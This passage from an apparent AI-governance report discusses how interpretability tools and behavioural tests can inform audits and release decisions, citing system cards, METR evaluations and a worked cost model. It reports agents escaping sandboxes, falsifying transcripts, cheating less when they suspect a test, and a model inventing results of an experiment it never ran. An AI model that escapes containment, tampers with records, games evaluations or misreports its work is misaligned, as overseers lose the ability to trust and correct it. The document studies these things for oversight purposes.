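A model can also tamper with the record of its behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board, with no readings of the model's internals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated,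 all on a small scale. The incident is consistent with Redwood Research's prediction, since investigators acted on behaviour alone, but it shows that behavioural evidence isn't always trustworthy.

An unspoken belief may still show up in behaviour when testers compare many transcripts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment with an unusually obvious hint, but it didn't require anyone to interpret an activation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a related experiment in which removing remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning made covert misbehaviour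 more common, and inserting such remarks made it less common.

Internal evidence can help testers choose which of many possible comparisons to run. For PRISM-4, the regulation features suggest comparing its responses to an AI bill and a matching aviation bill. The board could then act on the responses without trusting the features. Redwood Research endorses this use, but warns that a hard enough search might make any model look misaligned, so testers should run the same search on an aligned model.

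The two sides still disagree about faults that no safe test can reveal. For example, a model might misbehave only if it had real control of a company's computers. Redwood Research accepts that some harmful actions would leave no legible evidence in such cases. This makes better internal evidence more valuable without making existing tools more reliable. One way to build trust in a detector would be to check, after each real incident, whether it would have flagged the model beforehand.

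### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. By June, it was citing results from these methods in the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5, where it wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions and, according to interpretability analyses, was aware at the time that they were transgressive.

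Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains how such findings arise. An investigator agent based on Claude used an NLA to read transcripts, mostly ones from an early version of the model that monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond its behaviour. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat the model considers important, and judges that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

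In one example, a user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model could not run code in that session, but it wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's descriptions of those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

In the other, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting they turn to friends and a therapist. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the NLA described it as a "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a test.

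The card's account of this analysis doesn't say how many transcripts there were or how often each pattern appeared. Even those figures wouldn't show how common the patterns are in ordinary use, because most of the transcripts had already looked concerning.

Anthropic uses these readings as part of a wider argument that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, one of which is the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

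A clean result is reassuring only if the tool would probably have revealed a fault. In Anthropic's 2026 auditing game, agents with an NLA but no training data won at most 15% of the time. If an audit caught 15% of real faults and never flagged a sound model, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%.

### Separating the transcript from the tool

CHIVE found no benefit from three activation-reading tools. In discussing how to interpret system cards, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future reports state which information is visible in the transcript and which comes only from the tool. In the browser game, the transcript already shows that the model reported a test it couldn't have run. The NLA adds evidence that the model knew this and wasn't confused.

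Even that addition is uncertain without a transcript-only baseline, because another model that read only the conversation might also call the results invented.

Karvonen and colleagues also advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better. Claims about a model's beliefs often imply a cause. Suppose a model bypasses a permission check, and a tool indicates that it considered the bypass legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it known the bypass was forbidden. The best check is to change the prompt or the activations and see what the model does, although it can be difficult to change only the suspected cause. The timing of a reading also matters, because one taken after a deceptive act may reflect a memory of deception rather than an intention to deceive.

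This advice applies to a prominent figure in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator read each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

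The 43% therefore rests on causal claims inferred from the tools' output. cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Repeating an experiment like peralice's across many tasks would provide that estimate.

### Who audited, and with what access?

Readers also need to know how an audit came about. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report cover six features of the audit, and explain its justifications, assumptions and limitations. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals and a separate evaluation of the same model by METR (2026) show why these features matter:

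| Feature | Anthropic's analysis of internals | METR's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who audited | Anthropic, with an investigator based on Claude | METR |
| What they examined | Differences between internal readings and visible text or behaviour | Ability to do AI research |
| How | NLA readings, grouped by Claude and rated on a five-point scale | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests |
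| Access and resources | Activations from an early version | Ten business days of remote access, with visible reasoning |
| Integrity | The developer audited its own model | Unpaid agreement |
| Review | People reviewed the findings | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |

Anthropic had the activations but also an interest in the result. METR, which was more independent, relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, and states in its summary on Mythos 5.2 that its main conclusion rests on that information and one task. A regulator would want to know about Anthropic's interest and METR's reliance on Anthropic before deciding how much weight to give either conclusion.

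Staufer and colleagues gave 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 a score of 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each feature. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors examined, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, only two called for reporting on access and eight on integrity. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the audits, and a reader can't easily verify what an auditor discloses.

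None of the 20 reports said what would make its findings out of date. This omission matters especially for internal evidence, because further training can change what a feature or an NLA description means. A report on PRISM-4 should therefore identify the exact model version the readings came from.

More evidence can't make up for missing context of this kind. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point about the logs of AI agents. If a rule requires a user's approval and the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

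### Starting an inquiry or stopping a release

A board needs much less evidence to start an inquiry than to stop a release. In the earlier example, the safety board loses 5 units if it releases a biased model and 1 if it holds back a sound one. If the board has to decide immediately and the probability of bias is p, it should hold the model when 5p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 17%.

Now suppose the board can first order an inquiry that costs 0.2 units. The inquiry exposes 90% of biased models through their behaviour and never accuses a sound one. The board would hold any model that the inquiry exposed and release the others. Its expected losses are:

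- 5p if it releases the model immediately
- 0.2 + 0.5p if it orders an inquiry
- 1 − p if it holds the model without an inquiry

The inquiry is the best choice when p is between about 4% and 53%. If the board starts with a 2% suspicion, the examples of internal evidence in this report lead to different decisions:

| Evidence | Probability of bias | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Release |
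| A flag from a detector the board half trusts | 5% | Inquiry |
| The "criticism of government" feature | 14% | Inquiry |
| A flag from a detector the board fully trusts | 66% | Hold |

Internal evidence that is too weak to stop a release can therefore still justify an inquiry, which may produce the behavioural evidence that Redwood Research considers necessary. But the inquiry has to be able to expose the fault. If PRISM-4 recognised tests so well that an inquiry exposed only 20% of biased models, an inquiry would never be the best choice. The board would then have to release or hold the model on the evidence it already had, and the threshold for holding it would be 17%. The trusted detector would provide enough evidence to meet that threshold, but the feature alone would not.

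Companies also have options between an inquiry and a stop. Redwood Research suggests that employees who find evidence from inside a model convincing could change how they use and monitor it, as long as this adds little burden. Researchers could also use a detector to study ways of removing misalignment, although training a model against the detector may teach the model to evade it.

A company can act on evidence from inside a model more easily if it agrees on a rule in advance. Redwood Research suggests a commitment or even a binding contract, which would work like a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Existing thresholds are often vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody has specified what result would have crossed it.

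The company could promise an inquiry if the "criticism of government" feature is more active in PRISM-4 than in 95% of sound comparison models. It could also promise to delay the release if PRISM-4 is harsher on AI bills than on matching aviation bills by more than a stated margin. The board would then have to persuade people to accept these rules before anyone knew which decision they would lead to.
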